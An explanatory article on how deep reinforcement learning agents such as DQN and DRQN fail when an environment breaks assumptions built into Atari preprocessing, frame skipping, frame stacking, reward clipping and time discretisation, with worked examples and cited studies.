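# How deep reinforcement learning agents fail when an environment breaks their assumptions about perception

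## What a deep reinforcement learning agent assumes about its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the **agent**, learns by trial and error how to act on its **environment** to collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network. Such agents have matched or beaten strong human players at Go, chess and many video games, but their success depends on assumptions about what they will observe and when. The designer makes some of these assumptions by deciding, for example, how far to shrink an image or how often the agent may act. Others arise when the network comes to depend on conditions that happened to hold during training. An agent may fail in an environment that breaks one of these assumptions, even if a person would find that environment no harder.

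### States and observations

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. In an Atari game, the observation is the image on the screen, the actions are joystick positions and the fire button, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's **policy** is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its **return** is the total reward it collects over an episode, such as one game. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by maximising r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

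The usual mathematical description of the environment is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a function that gives the reward for each action in each state, and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state. The next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state can act optimally without remembering the past.

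Few agents receive the state itself, so a partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Two different states can produce the same observation. For example, a photograph of a ball in flight doesn't show whether the ball is going up or down. A policy that uses only the current observation is therefore not optimal in general. The agent can instead keep a running estimate of which state it is in, or base its choice on several past observations. It must compress its history into what *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) calls an "agent state", and the information kept in that state limits how good its policy can be.

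Atari games are partially observable because the agent never receives the emulator's internal state, and a single screen cannot show the full situation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) acknowledged this in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent from which much later work descends. In theory, they solved the problem by treating the entire sequence of screens and actions as the state. But a network with a fixed-size input cannot easily take in sequences of varying length, so in practice they gave it the last four frames.

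### From the screen to the network

DQN learned to play seven games from pixels and score alone, using the same network for each. Researchers have since standardised the steps between the emulator and that network, and the common software libraries now apply most of them by default. One example is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The emulator draws 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in a palette of 128 colours.

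With a **frame skip** of 4, the agent chooses an action every four frames, or fifteen times a second, and the emulator repeats that action for all four frames. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games with the same amount of computation. Hessel and colleagues also mention that an agent that holds each action for longer wastes less of its exploration on jittering back and forth.

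The pipeline keeps the last two of those four frames and merges them, taking the brighter value at each pixel. This compensates for flicker, since Atari games do not always draw every object in every frame. The 2013 paper does not describe this step, though it is now standard. The pipeline then converts the merged image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84×84, reducing 33,600 coloured pixels to 7,056 grey ones. The original version shrank the image to 110×84 and then cropped it to the playing area, because the software for the network required a square.

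One such image shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so the pipeline adds the three previous images to form a **frame stack** of 4, which covers about a quarter of a second of play. Castro argues that the stack is best understood as a remedy for partial observability, and reports that changing either the stack or the skip can alter DQN's performance considerably.

The stack goes into a **convolutional network**, a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In the 2013 design, the first layer has 16 filters, each covering an 8×8 patch of all four images and moving four pixels at a time. This layer needs 4,096 weights, plus a constant for each filter. A layer of the same output size that connected every pixel to every unit would need about 180 million weights. Using so few weights relies on the assumption that a useful pattern fits inside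 a small patch and is worth detecting the same way wherever it appears. The next layer has 32 filters, followed by 256 units that each connect to every output of that layer, and then one output for each action.

Each of the network's outputs estimates the discounted return from taking a particular action. Training moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The rule uses the next stack of images, s′, as though it were the state. If two situations produce identical stacks, the network must give each action the same value in both, even if the best action is left in one and right in the other.

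The pipeline also clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, because scores differ enormously between games and large rewards produce large changes to the network. Clipping let Mnih and colleagues use one learning rate for every game, but they noted that it also prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. Hessel and colleagues point out that when every reward exceeds 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, regardless of how much.

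The following table pairs each step with what it assumes. The environments in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Step | What it assumes | An environment that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip of 4 | One action remains suitable for four frames | A game that demands two different moves within a twentieth of a second |
| Maximum over two frames | The brighter of two pixels is the one that matters | A small dark missile crossing a white sky, which the merged image erases |
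| Greyscale | Objects that differ in colour also differ in brightness | A red key and a green key of equal brightness, only one of which opens the door |
| Reduction to 84×84 | Nothing important is as small as a pixel or two | A map on which a single pixel marks the target |
| Frame stack of 4 | The last quarter of a second reveals all that matters of the past | A maze with a sign at the entrance that names the correct exit |
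| Convolutional network | Nearby pixels belong together, and a pattern means much the same anywhere | A screen whose pixels a fixed rule has shuffled |
| Clipped reward | The number of rewards is a good guide to their total | A choice between a coin worth 1 and a chest worth 1,000 |

Breaking each of these assumptions has a different effect. Greyscale conversion destroys information. If the two keys look the same to the network, it cannot learn which to pick up, however long it trains, and this limits its return. The shuffled screen still contains every pixel of the original. A convolutional network loses only the advantage of its design, so a good policy may exist but be hard to find. Clipping changes the goal rather than the image or the network, so an agent that keeps collecting coins may have learned exactly what its training rewarded.

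Designers chose these settings because they worked on Atari, and Hessel and colleagues warn that the effort of choosing them is easy to overlook when later researchers inherit the values. Their own agent replaced several of these settings with components that adapt during training. Common benchmarking practice makes the problem worse. Castro writes that researchers would ideally tune an algorithm on one set of games and evaluate it on another, but many now use the same set for both. A good score may then partly reflect how well the settings suit those games.

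### Built-in and learned assumptions

Everything in the table is a **built-in assumption**, a property of the environment that the designer built into the input processing, the network or the learning rule before training. A **learned assumption** is a regularity of the training environment that the policy learned to rely on. Suppose the exit is beside a green lamp in every training level. A policy that heads for green lamps will collect full reward, and nothing in training distinguishes it from a policy that heads for exits. The policy that heads for lamps relies on a **shortcut**, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't part of the task.

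Agents can learn assumptions about timing as well as appearance. The Atari console is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with an earlier method that relied heavily on finding one successful sequence of actions, and they doubted that the earlier method's strategies would withstand random disturbances. Researchers now commonly begin each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. By default, the emulator now also repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25, regardless of the agent's choice. Both measures make it harder for a policy to rely on repeating an exact sequence.

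An environment is **atypical** for an agent if it breaks an assumption of either kind. An experimenter can expose an agent to such an environment in two ways, which discussions of the subject often conflate. In Breakout with shuffled pixels, for example, one experiment trains a new agent on the shuffled game to test whether it can learn. Another takes a policy already trained on ordinary Breakout and runs it on the shuffled game with no further training, which is a **zero-shot test**. Either experiment may produce a low score. In the first, a low score is evidence that the learner is poorly suited to the environment, and the convolutional filters are a likely cause. In the zero-shot test, a low score is not evidence against the filters in particular, because a network without them would also have learned what each pixel means in the ordinary game and would also fail once the pixels moved.

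Retraining helps to separate assumptions the agent learned from those built into its design. If the agent recovers after training in the changed environment, its design can handle the change, and its earlier policy relied on something that was no longer true. If a new agent can't learn there either, a built-in assumption may be at fault, but the environment may also be harder, so a fair comparison needs another learner that succeeds in it.

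Failure also varies in extent. In **total failure**, the agent performs at or near the level of random play throughout the environment. In **patterned failure**, it plays competently except when it encounters a particular arrangement in space or time. For example, an agent that cannot tell the red key from the green one may cross every room without trouble and fail only at locked doors. Breaking either kind of assumption can cause either extent of failure, so the extent alone does not show which kind was broken.

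### Why no learner can do without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that an agent cannot do without assumptions entirely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, a learner predicts whether its oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learning algorithms. Every algorithm predicts all three days correctly in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every day in one.

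When an algorithm predicts one of two possible observations on each of three days, there are eight possible histories. If all eight are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of one half, including one that always predicts the opposite of what it has observed so far. This is because each pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, fits exactly one history. The first guess, and whether it was a hit, determine what happened on the first day. That day determines the second guess, which together with the second hit or miss determines the second day, and so on. The eight patterns of hits and misses are therefore equally likely too.

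The theorem concerns prediction, but the example becomes a reinforcement learning problem if each correct guess earns a reward of 1, and the counting does not change. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude from it that any procedure that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states a related result that requires no averaging. Every learner fails on some tasks on which other learners succeed, so any agent will fail in some atypical environment that a different agent could master.

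The averaging argument does not show how often such environments occur in practice, because it gives equal weight to every possible history. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since it makes past observations uninformative about future ones. Igel and Toussaint examine the related theorems about optimisation, where the task is to search for the best value of a function. They show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always yields another problem in the set. The problems people want to solve are unlikely to form such a set.

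Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this point in terms of compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Among all strings of n bits, the share with a complexity of n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, so almost all the problems it covers are noise. Real data, by contrast, compress well, and neural networks are biased toward simple patterns.

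In the same paper, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, such as records of airline delays and advertising clicks, arranged the columns as though they were pixels, and trained convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated, which breaks the central assumption of the design, but the networks still generalised to new examples. A mismatch of this sort therefore does not always prevent learning. However, this evidence comes from classification, where someone else has collected and labelled the examples. An agent must find its own rewards, and if it learns too slowly to reach any, it has nothing further to learn from.

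Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish between problems on which a learner generalises poorly and unusual test cases on which a trained model fails. The no-free-lunch theorems address only the first, so they do not explain why a policy that has mastered one version of a game fails in another.

### Measuring failure

A raw score means little by itself. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about DQN, gives the customary scale, on which random play counts as 0 per cent and a professional human games tester as 100:

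100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Human-normalised scores vary widely in the 2013 results, which use an expert player as the human standard. In Breakout, random play scored 1.2, the human 31 and DQN 168, giving DQN a normalised score of about 560 per cent. In Seaquest, a submarine game, random play scored 110, the human 28,010 and DQN 1,705, giving DQN about 6 per cent. That low percentage does not mean total failure, since DQN scored more than fifteen times as much as random play.

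To measure the effect of a broken assumption, we should therefore compare the agent's score with its own score in the original environment rather than with a human's. The original score can replace the human score in the formula. A Breakout agent that falls from 168 to 5 has kept about 2 per cent of its advantage over random play, which we can reasonably call total failure. When the experiment trains a new agent in the changed environment, the original score should come from the same algorithm with the same amount of training.

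Comparing one pair of agents proves little, because identical agents trained in identical environments can perform very differently. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of the runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed. If an experimenter trains one PPO agent on that task and another on an altered version, and the alteration has no effect, there is still about a 21 per cent chance that the first agent will succeed and the second will fail.

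Atari agents' performance also varies between training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN 100 times on each of five games and placed the results on a scale from the lowest to the highest performance in each game. Late in training, the 5th-percentile run scored about 8 and the 95th-percentile run about 32, averaged over the games. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, scored much higher, at about 61 and 82 for the same percentiles, but its runs were spread almost as widely.

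The usual graph of an average with an error band can hide all this. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows, however much the runs differ. The standard deviation measures spread, but it suits results that cluster around a middle value. On the pendulum task the runs formed two groups, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not cover the cluster of failures near zero. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting percentiles and showing individual runs. Small samples can also miss failures altogether. If 30 per cent of runs fail, a set of five will contain no failure about one time in six.

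Zero-shot tests avoid part of the problem because the experimenter can run the same policy in both environments. But another training run may produce a policy that depends on a different cue, so the experimenter still needs to test several independently trained policies.

A failure that occurs only in a particular arrangement of the environment is harder to detect. If that arrangement appears in 2 per cent of episodes and the agent receives no reward in any of them, its average return falls by roughly 2 per cent, far less than the usual difference between two runs. To find such a failure, an experimenter has to suspect the arrangement, construct it, and score those episodes separately.

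## Frame skipping, flicker and short memory

Timing can create such arrangements. With a frame skip of 4, the standard pipeline uses only two of every four frames, so an object reaches the network only if the game draws it in at least one of those two. The skip also limits where the agent can be when it next chooses an action, and the frame stack limits how much of the past the agent can use.

### Objects that fall between observations

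If the frames are numbered from 1, the first observation merges frames 3 and 4, the second merges frames 7 and 8, and so on. If a game draws a bright missile in one frame out of every four, the missile appears in every observation when drawn in frames 4, 8 and 12, but in none when drawn in frames 2, 6 and 10. The two versions differ by a thirtieth of a second, and a person watching the screen could hardly tell them apart.

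| Observation | Frames merged | Missile in frames 4, 8, 12, … | Missile in frames 2, 6, 10, … | Missile in frames 3, 6, 9, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | present | absent | present |
| 2 | 7 and 8 | present | absent | absent |
| 3 | 11 and 12 | present | absent | present |
| 4 | 15 and 16 | present | absent | present |
| 5 | 19 and 20 | present | absent | absent |
| 6 | 23 and 24 | present | absent | present |

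A missile that the game draws in every third frame, as in the last column, is missing from every third observation. This does little harm, because the frame stack holds four consecutive observations, and at least two of them show the missile.

With frames 3 and 4 of every four merged, a missile can stay hidden permanently only if its period is a multiple of four. If it appears every three, five, six or seven frames, its position within each group of four changes, so it eventually appears in a merged frame. If its period is a multiple of four, its position never changes, and half of the possible positions leave it invisible. Without merging, three quarters of them would.

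Isolated events are less of a problem. A flash that lasts one frame has a 50% chance of reaching the network, and one that lasts two frames has a 75% chance. Anything that stays on the screen for at least three frames, a twentieth of a second, always reaches it.

Sampling can also distort motion. Suppose an agent receives only every fourth frame, and a radar arm turns clockwise full circle every five frames. Between observations, the arm moves four fifths of a circle. An arm that moved one fifth of a circle anticlockwise in the same time would produce identical images, so the agent could not tell which way to dodge.

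### The lasers in Space Invaders

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues found that a frame skip of 4 made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent because of the timing of their blinking. They used a skip of 3 for that game, the only setting that differed between their seven games. If the blinking repeats every two or four frames, a skip of 3 passes through each phase in turn, so every stack of four observations contains the laser at least once, which may be why the change worked.

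Mnih and colleagues gave no score for Space Invaders with a skip of 4, so it is unknown how much the invisible lasers affected DQN's score. With a skip of 3, which made the lasers visible, DQN averaged 581, compared with 179 for random play and 3,690 for the human expert. They attributed the remaining gap between DQN and the human to the need for strategies that extend over long periods.

DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN went back to a skip of 4 for every game. In *Invisible lasers in Space Invaders under frame_skip=4*, a post on a forum for DQN users, Huang (2016) asked what had happened to the lasers, which were missing from the game window when Huang ran the emulator but present in the image that the agent received. Other users explained that the emulator averaged the last two frames, while DeepMind's code took their maximum. Averaging halves the contrast of a laser that appears in only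 one of the two frames, whereas taking the maximum keeps a bright laser at full strength.

By then it was the person watching who could not see the lasers, and Huang complained that this made it hard to judge whether the agent was dodging them. To know what an agent can perceive, a designer has to inspect the processed images, since the game window may show more or less than they do. Even merging two frames can miss an object that the game draws once every four frames, as the table shows.

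### Actions that overshoot

Repeating each action for several frames can put a goal out of reach even when the agent receives the full state. For example, an agent on a ring of twelve states, numbered 0 to 11, starts in state 0 and can step forward, step back or stop. Stopping ends the episode, and earns a reward of 1 if the agent is in the goal state.

With a frame skip of 4, each choice to step moves the agent four states around the ring. Moving forward from state 0, it reaches 4, then 8, then 0 again. Moving back, it visits the same states in reverse, so it can only make decisions in these three states. If the goal is state 8, the agent can reach it with one choice to step back. If the goal is state 11, the agent can never obtain the reward, even though that state is next to the start and the agent passes through it whenever it moves forward from 8 to 0.

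No policy that acts every four frames can stop in state 11, so more training, a larger network or a perfect memory cannot help. A player who could act on every frame would step back once and stop. If each episode places the goal in one of the twelve states at random, the best possible agent succeeds in a quarter of episodes. Its failures follow a pattern, but they are not caused by a fault in perception.

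The number of reachable states is 12 divided by the largest common factor of 12 and 4, which gives 3. Adding a thirteenth state to the ring removes the common factor and makes every state reachable, though the agent then needs six forward moves to get to state 11. The restriction matters less in many games because targets are wide enough to hit without stopping at an exact point. It matters most where success depends on a precise position or a very short action.

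### A quarter of a second of history

A frame stack of 4 contains frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. These span fourteen frames, or 0.23 seconds, which is long enough to show how most objects are moving.

The stack does not help the agent remember anything for longer. If an enemy walks behind a wall and stays there for a second, the stack no longer contains any sign of it. Unless the screen keeps a record, the agent will also fail if it has to enter a code it was shown at the start, avoid rooms it has already searched or count how often a bell has rung.

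Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, could not identify any game that remained partially observable given the last four frames among the 49 Atari games on which DeepMind had tested DQN. They gave Blackjack, where the dealer's cards are hidden, as an example of a game that would, but the emulator did not support it. Good results on those 49 games are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent copes when it needs a longer memory.

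A longer stack can help, but the required length depends on the environment. In a T-maze, the agent sees a cue, walks down a corridor and must remember the cue to choose the correct turn at the end. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives the necessary stack length as L + 2 for a corridor of length L, if the cue appears at the start. When the agent has to fetch the cue itself, that length suffices only for the optimal policy. An agent that is still learning may wander between the cue and the turn, so the cue can drop out of the stack before the agent can learn what it means.

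Castro trained DQN with different frame skips and frame stacks on Atari-5, a set of five games that other researchers had selected because results on them predict results on the full collection. He trained five agents for each setting and plotted their average performance with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The curves differed widely, which Castro uses as part of his argument that frame stacking is a remedy for partial observability. If every image contained the full state, performance would not depend so heavily on the number of images the agent received.

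This argument is stronger for the stack than for the skip, because changing the skip also changes how quickly the agent can react, how much time the stack covers and how much practice the agent gets. A stack of 4 covers less than a tenth of a second with a skip of 1 and about one second with a skip of 16. Over 200 million frames, an agent makes 50 million decisions with a skip of 4 and 25 million with a skip of 8. A difference in scores could come from any of these changes. An experiment could at least hold the covered time constant by lengthening the stack as it shortened the skip.

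### Flickering Pong

Four frames seemed to be enough for ordinary Atari games, so Hausknecht and Stone built a game in which they would not be. In Flickering Pong, the whole screen has a 50 per cent chance of going blank at each step. To return the ball, the agent needs to know where the ball is heading, which requires seeing it at least twice. A stack of four observations contains fewer than two sightings 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for a stack of ten.

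They compared DQN with stacks of four and ten images against a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), which received a single image at each step. A **recurrent network** keeps a set of numbers called its hidden state and updates them at every step from their previous values and the new observation. DRQN replaced DQN's first fully connected layer with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network in which learned gates control what the hidden state keeps and discards. They trained DRQN on sequences of ten steps, so it learned from the same length of history as the DQN with a stack of ten.

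Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. DQN did better with ten frames than with four, but still struggled to score above zero. In the reported comparison, DRQN averaged 12.1 and DQN −9.9. By contrast, the 2013 version of DQN had scored 20 on ordinary Pong.

Hausknecht and Stone then varied how often the screen went blank for the agents they had trained with flicker. DRQN improved as it received more screens and played almost perfectly when it received them all. The DQN with a stack of ten screens performed best close to the rate of flicker it had trained with and got worse as more of the game became visible, because its policy had learned to depend on the timing of the blank screens.

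They also ran the opposite test, training agents on nine ordinary games and testing them with flicker. Both types of agent lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share at every rate of flicker. To find out what the recurrent layer did during blank screens, they replayed the same games of Pong with every screen visible and compared the layer's values. During blank screens, the values were about as far from their counterparts in the fully visible game as from the values at the last visible screen. DRQN had evidently updated its estimate of the game's state while the screen was blank, but only partly.

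Pong was an exception. When Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on flickering versions of nine other games, DRQN was not significantly better than DQN on any of them, and on Beam Rider it scored 618 to DQN's 1,686. Results on the ordinary versions were mixed. DRQN scored 2,875 on Frostbite, compared with 519 for DQN, but less than half as much as DQN on Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic advantage over stacking frames. Each evaluation averaged ten episodes, which does not measure how much the result would vary if they retrained the agent.

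Hausknecht and Stone also tried combining the two methods by giving the LSTM a stack of four images, but saw no improvement. With recurrence, each learning update over ten steps took about 77 milliseconds, compared with 27 for a DQN with a stack of ten images, but choosing an action was faster because the recurrent network processed only one new image.

When the screen is blank, it also helps the agent to know which actions it has taken since the last image. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) combined each observation with the agent's action before passing both to the LSTM. They reported good results in several partially observable environments, including flickering Atari games.

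### Acting without any observation

Blank screens in Flickering Pong usually come in short runs. In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) studied longer periods of blindness. Their agent moved through a maze and normally received its position, but in some squares it received nothing. The network encoded the last known position as a hidden state, and an LSTM updated that state after each action. Training pushed the network's estimate of future reward after several blind steps towards the estimate it would make if it could observe its position. The parameter N set the maximum number of blind steps covered in this training.

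In the first maze, the shortest route took 34 steps, including blind stretches of six to eight steps. Agents trained with N below 4 did not reach the goal in time. Agents with higher values reached it at some point, but only those with N = 7 came close to the shortest route. In a second maze with a 40-step route, the experimenters blinded the agent for more and more of the route. With N between 4 and 10, some agents completed the entire route blind, well beyond the length they had trained for.

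Performance fell sharply when N exceeded 10, but these agents also did badly with no blind squares, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of blindness. Ordonez and colleagues trained only three agents per setting and warned against drawing firm conclusions from these experiments.

The mazes also made it unusually easy to act blind. Each agent trained in a single maze with one fixed goal, and nothing moved except the agent, so once it knew where it was, a fixed sequence of moves would take it to the goal. Even so, some agents got stuck repeating their last action, and a zigzag passage needed a much higher N than an open room. Pong would be harder for the same method because the opponent can do something unexpected while the screen is blank.

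### What memory can repair

DRQN could in principle remember an entire game, but its training sequences covered only ten decisions, or two thirds of a second with a skip of 4. The hidden state also started at zero in each sequence. Hausknecht and Stone noted that this made it harder for the network to learn to use information from before the sequence. DRQN may therefore have had little opportunity to learn when to use a longer memory.

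More recent work suggests that agents often don't need to learn how to store the past. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave recurrent units random weights and kept them fixed while training the surrounding layers as usual. In one of their agents, this cut the number of trainable weights from 1.12 million to about 332,000. Agents with frozen units still recalled information over hundreds of steps and performed comparably to fully trained ones on a wide range of tasks, including some with image observations. They did worse on a small number of tasks, usually by a modest amount.

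A simple recurrent unit shows how memory can work without training. If a unit multiplies its previous value by λ at each step and then adds the new observation, an observation from k steps ago has a weight of λᵏ. With λ = 0.99, 37 per cent of it is left after 100 steps, but only 0.004 per cent after 1,000. With λ = 0.5, almost nothing is left after 20 steps. A large random network contains many units with different decay rates, and the trained layers learn which ones to use. Freezing the weights fixes the range of decay rates, which builds in an assumption about how long the agent will need to remember things.

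Wang and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which frozen recurrent networks failed at tasks that required counting. Keeping a trace of every event is easier than keeping an exact total, so a network that succeeds at recall may still fail at other tasks that need memory.

Agents can fail even when a long frame stack contains everything they need. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a task on which five agents each received a stack of 160 observations. Three solved every episode, while the other two always headed for the same end. The average success rate was 80 per cent, so those two must have been right about half the time, no better than if they had ignored the history. On a task of finding five beacons, a stack that covered the whole episode produced the same results as a single observation.

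*Beyond Sliding Windows* proposes that the agent learn which observations to keep. An ordinary stack always discards the oldest one. With adaptive stacking, the agent chooses which to discard and learns to choose in a way that increases its reward. In the T-maze, it could in principle keep the cue and the current observation and discard all the other observations from the corridor, however long the corridor was, but it would have to learn to keep the cue before it had learned what the cue was for.

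None of these methods can store an observation that the agent never received. In the earlier example, the agent cannot see the missile in frames 2, 6 and 10 even with perfect memory, although it might learn to infer the missile from the damage it causes. Memory also doesn't help the agent that cannot stop in state 11.

### Learning how long to act

Letting the agent choose how long each action lasts addresses the problem of control more directly. In *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016) gave DQN two versions of every action, one lasting 4 frames and the other 20. This doubled the number of network outputs, and the agent selected the action and duration with the highest estimated return. The table shows the best average score from each agent's periodic tests and how often the trained agent chose the longer duration.

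| Game | Fixed skip of 4 | Choice of 4 or 20 | Decisions lasting 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,450 | 10,458 | 70% |
| Space Invaders | 1,189 | 2,796 | 79% |
| Alien | 2,085 | 3,114 | 71% |

Part of the improvement may come from extra experience. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured training by the number of decisions, and by the end the average decision lasted about four times as long as with a fixed skip of 4, so the agent played much more of the game in the same number of decisions. Being able to switch between long and short actions evidently also helped, because a DQN with a fixed skip of 20 also got extra play in Seaquest but scored only 1,707.

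The best fixed skip also depends on the learner. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained by an evolutionary method did best in Seaquest with a skip of 180 frames, or three seconds. They argue that with long actions the agent doesn't have to learn what to do in every intermediate situation, while short actions let it react when several enemies attack at once.

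The available durations still determine what the agent can do. In the twelve-state ring, a choice between 4 and 20 frames would not help, because 20 frames take the agent once around the ring and eight states further, so it still ends in state 0, 4 or 8. Adding a duration of one frame would make every state reachable.

Choosing a frame skip is harder when there are more durations to choose from. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen et al., 2026) describes two ways to build a fighting-game agent that selects its own frame skip. One network has separate outputs for the action and its duration, while the other has one output for every combination of the two. With 20 actions and five durations, for example, the first needs 25 outputs and the second needs 100. The second can more easily learn that a punch should be short and a walk long, but it has more options to explore.

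An agent that commits to an action for 20 frames cannot react for a third of a second. *Select before Act* (2025) calls such methods open-loop and contrasts them with closed-loop methods, in which the agent checks the current state at each step and decides whether to repeat its last action. Closed-loop methods cope better with emergencies, but they must process a new observation at every step, so they lose much of the computational saving that made frame skipping attractive.

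Variable timing has also worked in imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations instead of learning from reward. *SkiP* (2026) describes robots that learned to make large jumps in some parts of a task and small movements in others. They needed 15 to 40 per cent fewer steps and succeeded at least as often. A reinforcement learning agent has a harder problem because it has no demonstrations to show where precision matters.

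### Adding randomness

Randomly varying the frame skip can prevent an object from staying invisible. According to Huang, the version of Space Invaders in OpenAI's Gym library randomly chose a skip of 2, 3 or 4 frames for each action. Suppose the game draws a missile every fourth frame, and an agent receives only the last frame of each interval. The random skips vary which part of the four-frame cycle the agent sees, so the missile will appear in about a quarter of observations in the long run.

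Random skips show the missile less reliably than a well-chosen fixed skip. About 34 per cent of four-observation stacks would not contain the missile, whereas with a fixed skip of 3 every stack would contain it exactly once. With random skips, however, the designer need not know the missile's period in advance. Random skips also make state 11 reachable in the ring. From state 1, 2 or 3, a move back has a one in three chance of ending there, and the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

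The emulator's random repetition of actions, or "sticky actions", changes what the agent does but not when it observes the game, so a missile that falls between observations stays hidden.

Sticky actions can still make an unreachable goal reachable by accident. Suppose the emulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25 at every frame. If an agent has just moved back from state 4 to state 0 and chooses to stop, it has about a 19 per cent chance of taking exactly one more step back and stopping in state 11. The same rule makes it harder to stop in state 8, because an agent that arrives there and chooses to stop has a 25 per cent chance of overshooting.

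## Fixed time steps, discounting and reward scale

An agent that acted on every frame would avoid many of these problems, because it would receive every image the game draws and could stop in any state of the ring. But the learning rule also depends on how long a step lasts, and if steps are too short, the agent may not learn which action is better. The choice of discount factor and reward size involves similar assumptions.

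### Why short steps make actions look alike

DQN compares estimates of each action's value, Q(s, a). This is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s for one step and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from the start. The two differ only in what the agent does during that first step, so the difference shrinks as the step gets shorter.

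To see how fast it shrinks, let δt be the length of a step in seconds, r(s, a) the reward per second, γ the discount per second and F(s, a) the rate at which action a changes the state. One step earns r(s, a)δt and moves the state by about F(s, a)δt, so

Q(s, a) ≈ r(s, a)δt + γ^δt V(s + F(s, a)δt)

For small δt, γ^δt is about 1 + δt ln γ, and the value of the new state is about V(s) + V′(s)F(s, a)δt, where V′(s) is the slope of the value function. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in δt² gives

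Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt [r(s, a) + V′(s)F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ]

The first term is the same for every action and does not shrink. Everything that depends on the action is multiplied by δt.

Suppose an agent can push a cart left or right at one metre per second, and the value of the cart's position rises by 1 for every metre to the right. The true values of the two actions then differ by 2δt, where δt is the time step in seconds. Suppose also that the network's estimate of each action's value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every decision.

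| Decisions per second | True difference in value | Chance of choosing left | Average speed to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.133 | 3% | 0.94 m/s |
| 60 | 0.033 | 32% | 0.36 m/s |
| 240 | 0.008 | 45% | 0.09 m/s |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 49% | 0.02 m/s |

Each wrong choice does less harm when steps are short, but wrong choices become so common that the cart hardly moves. A real network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so it might instead push the cart the wrong way for a long stretch. Errors that affect both actions equally do no harm, because they cancel when the agent compares the two actions.

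Frame skipping therefore helps the learning rule even when it hides objects. A skip of 4 makes the differences between actions roughly four times as large, which Hessel and colleagues list among its advantages.

### The collapse of Q-learning and a repair

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that Q(s, a) equals V(s) plus a term of order δt, the length of the time step, if the environment is deterministic and the value function is smooth. Leemon Baird had made the argument informally in the 1990s. In the limit of continuous time, Q no longer depends on the action, so Q-learning cannot learn which action is better. Adjusting the discount for the shorter step does not prevent this.

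The proof does not cover states where the value function jumps. For example, an agent can swing a pendulum upright in one movement from some positions, but has to rock it back and forth first from others. At the boundary between these positions, even a very short push can make a large difference to the value.

Short steps also weaken exploration. DQN explores by occasionally taking a random action, and when steps are very short these actions average out. If the cart's agent chose left or right at random at every decision, the standard deviation of the cart's position after one second would be 26 centimetres at 15 decisions per second but only 3 centimetres at 1,000.

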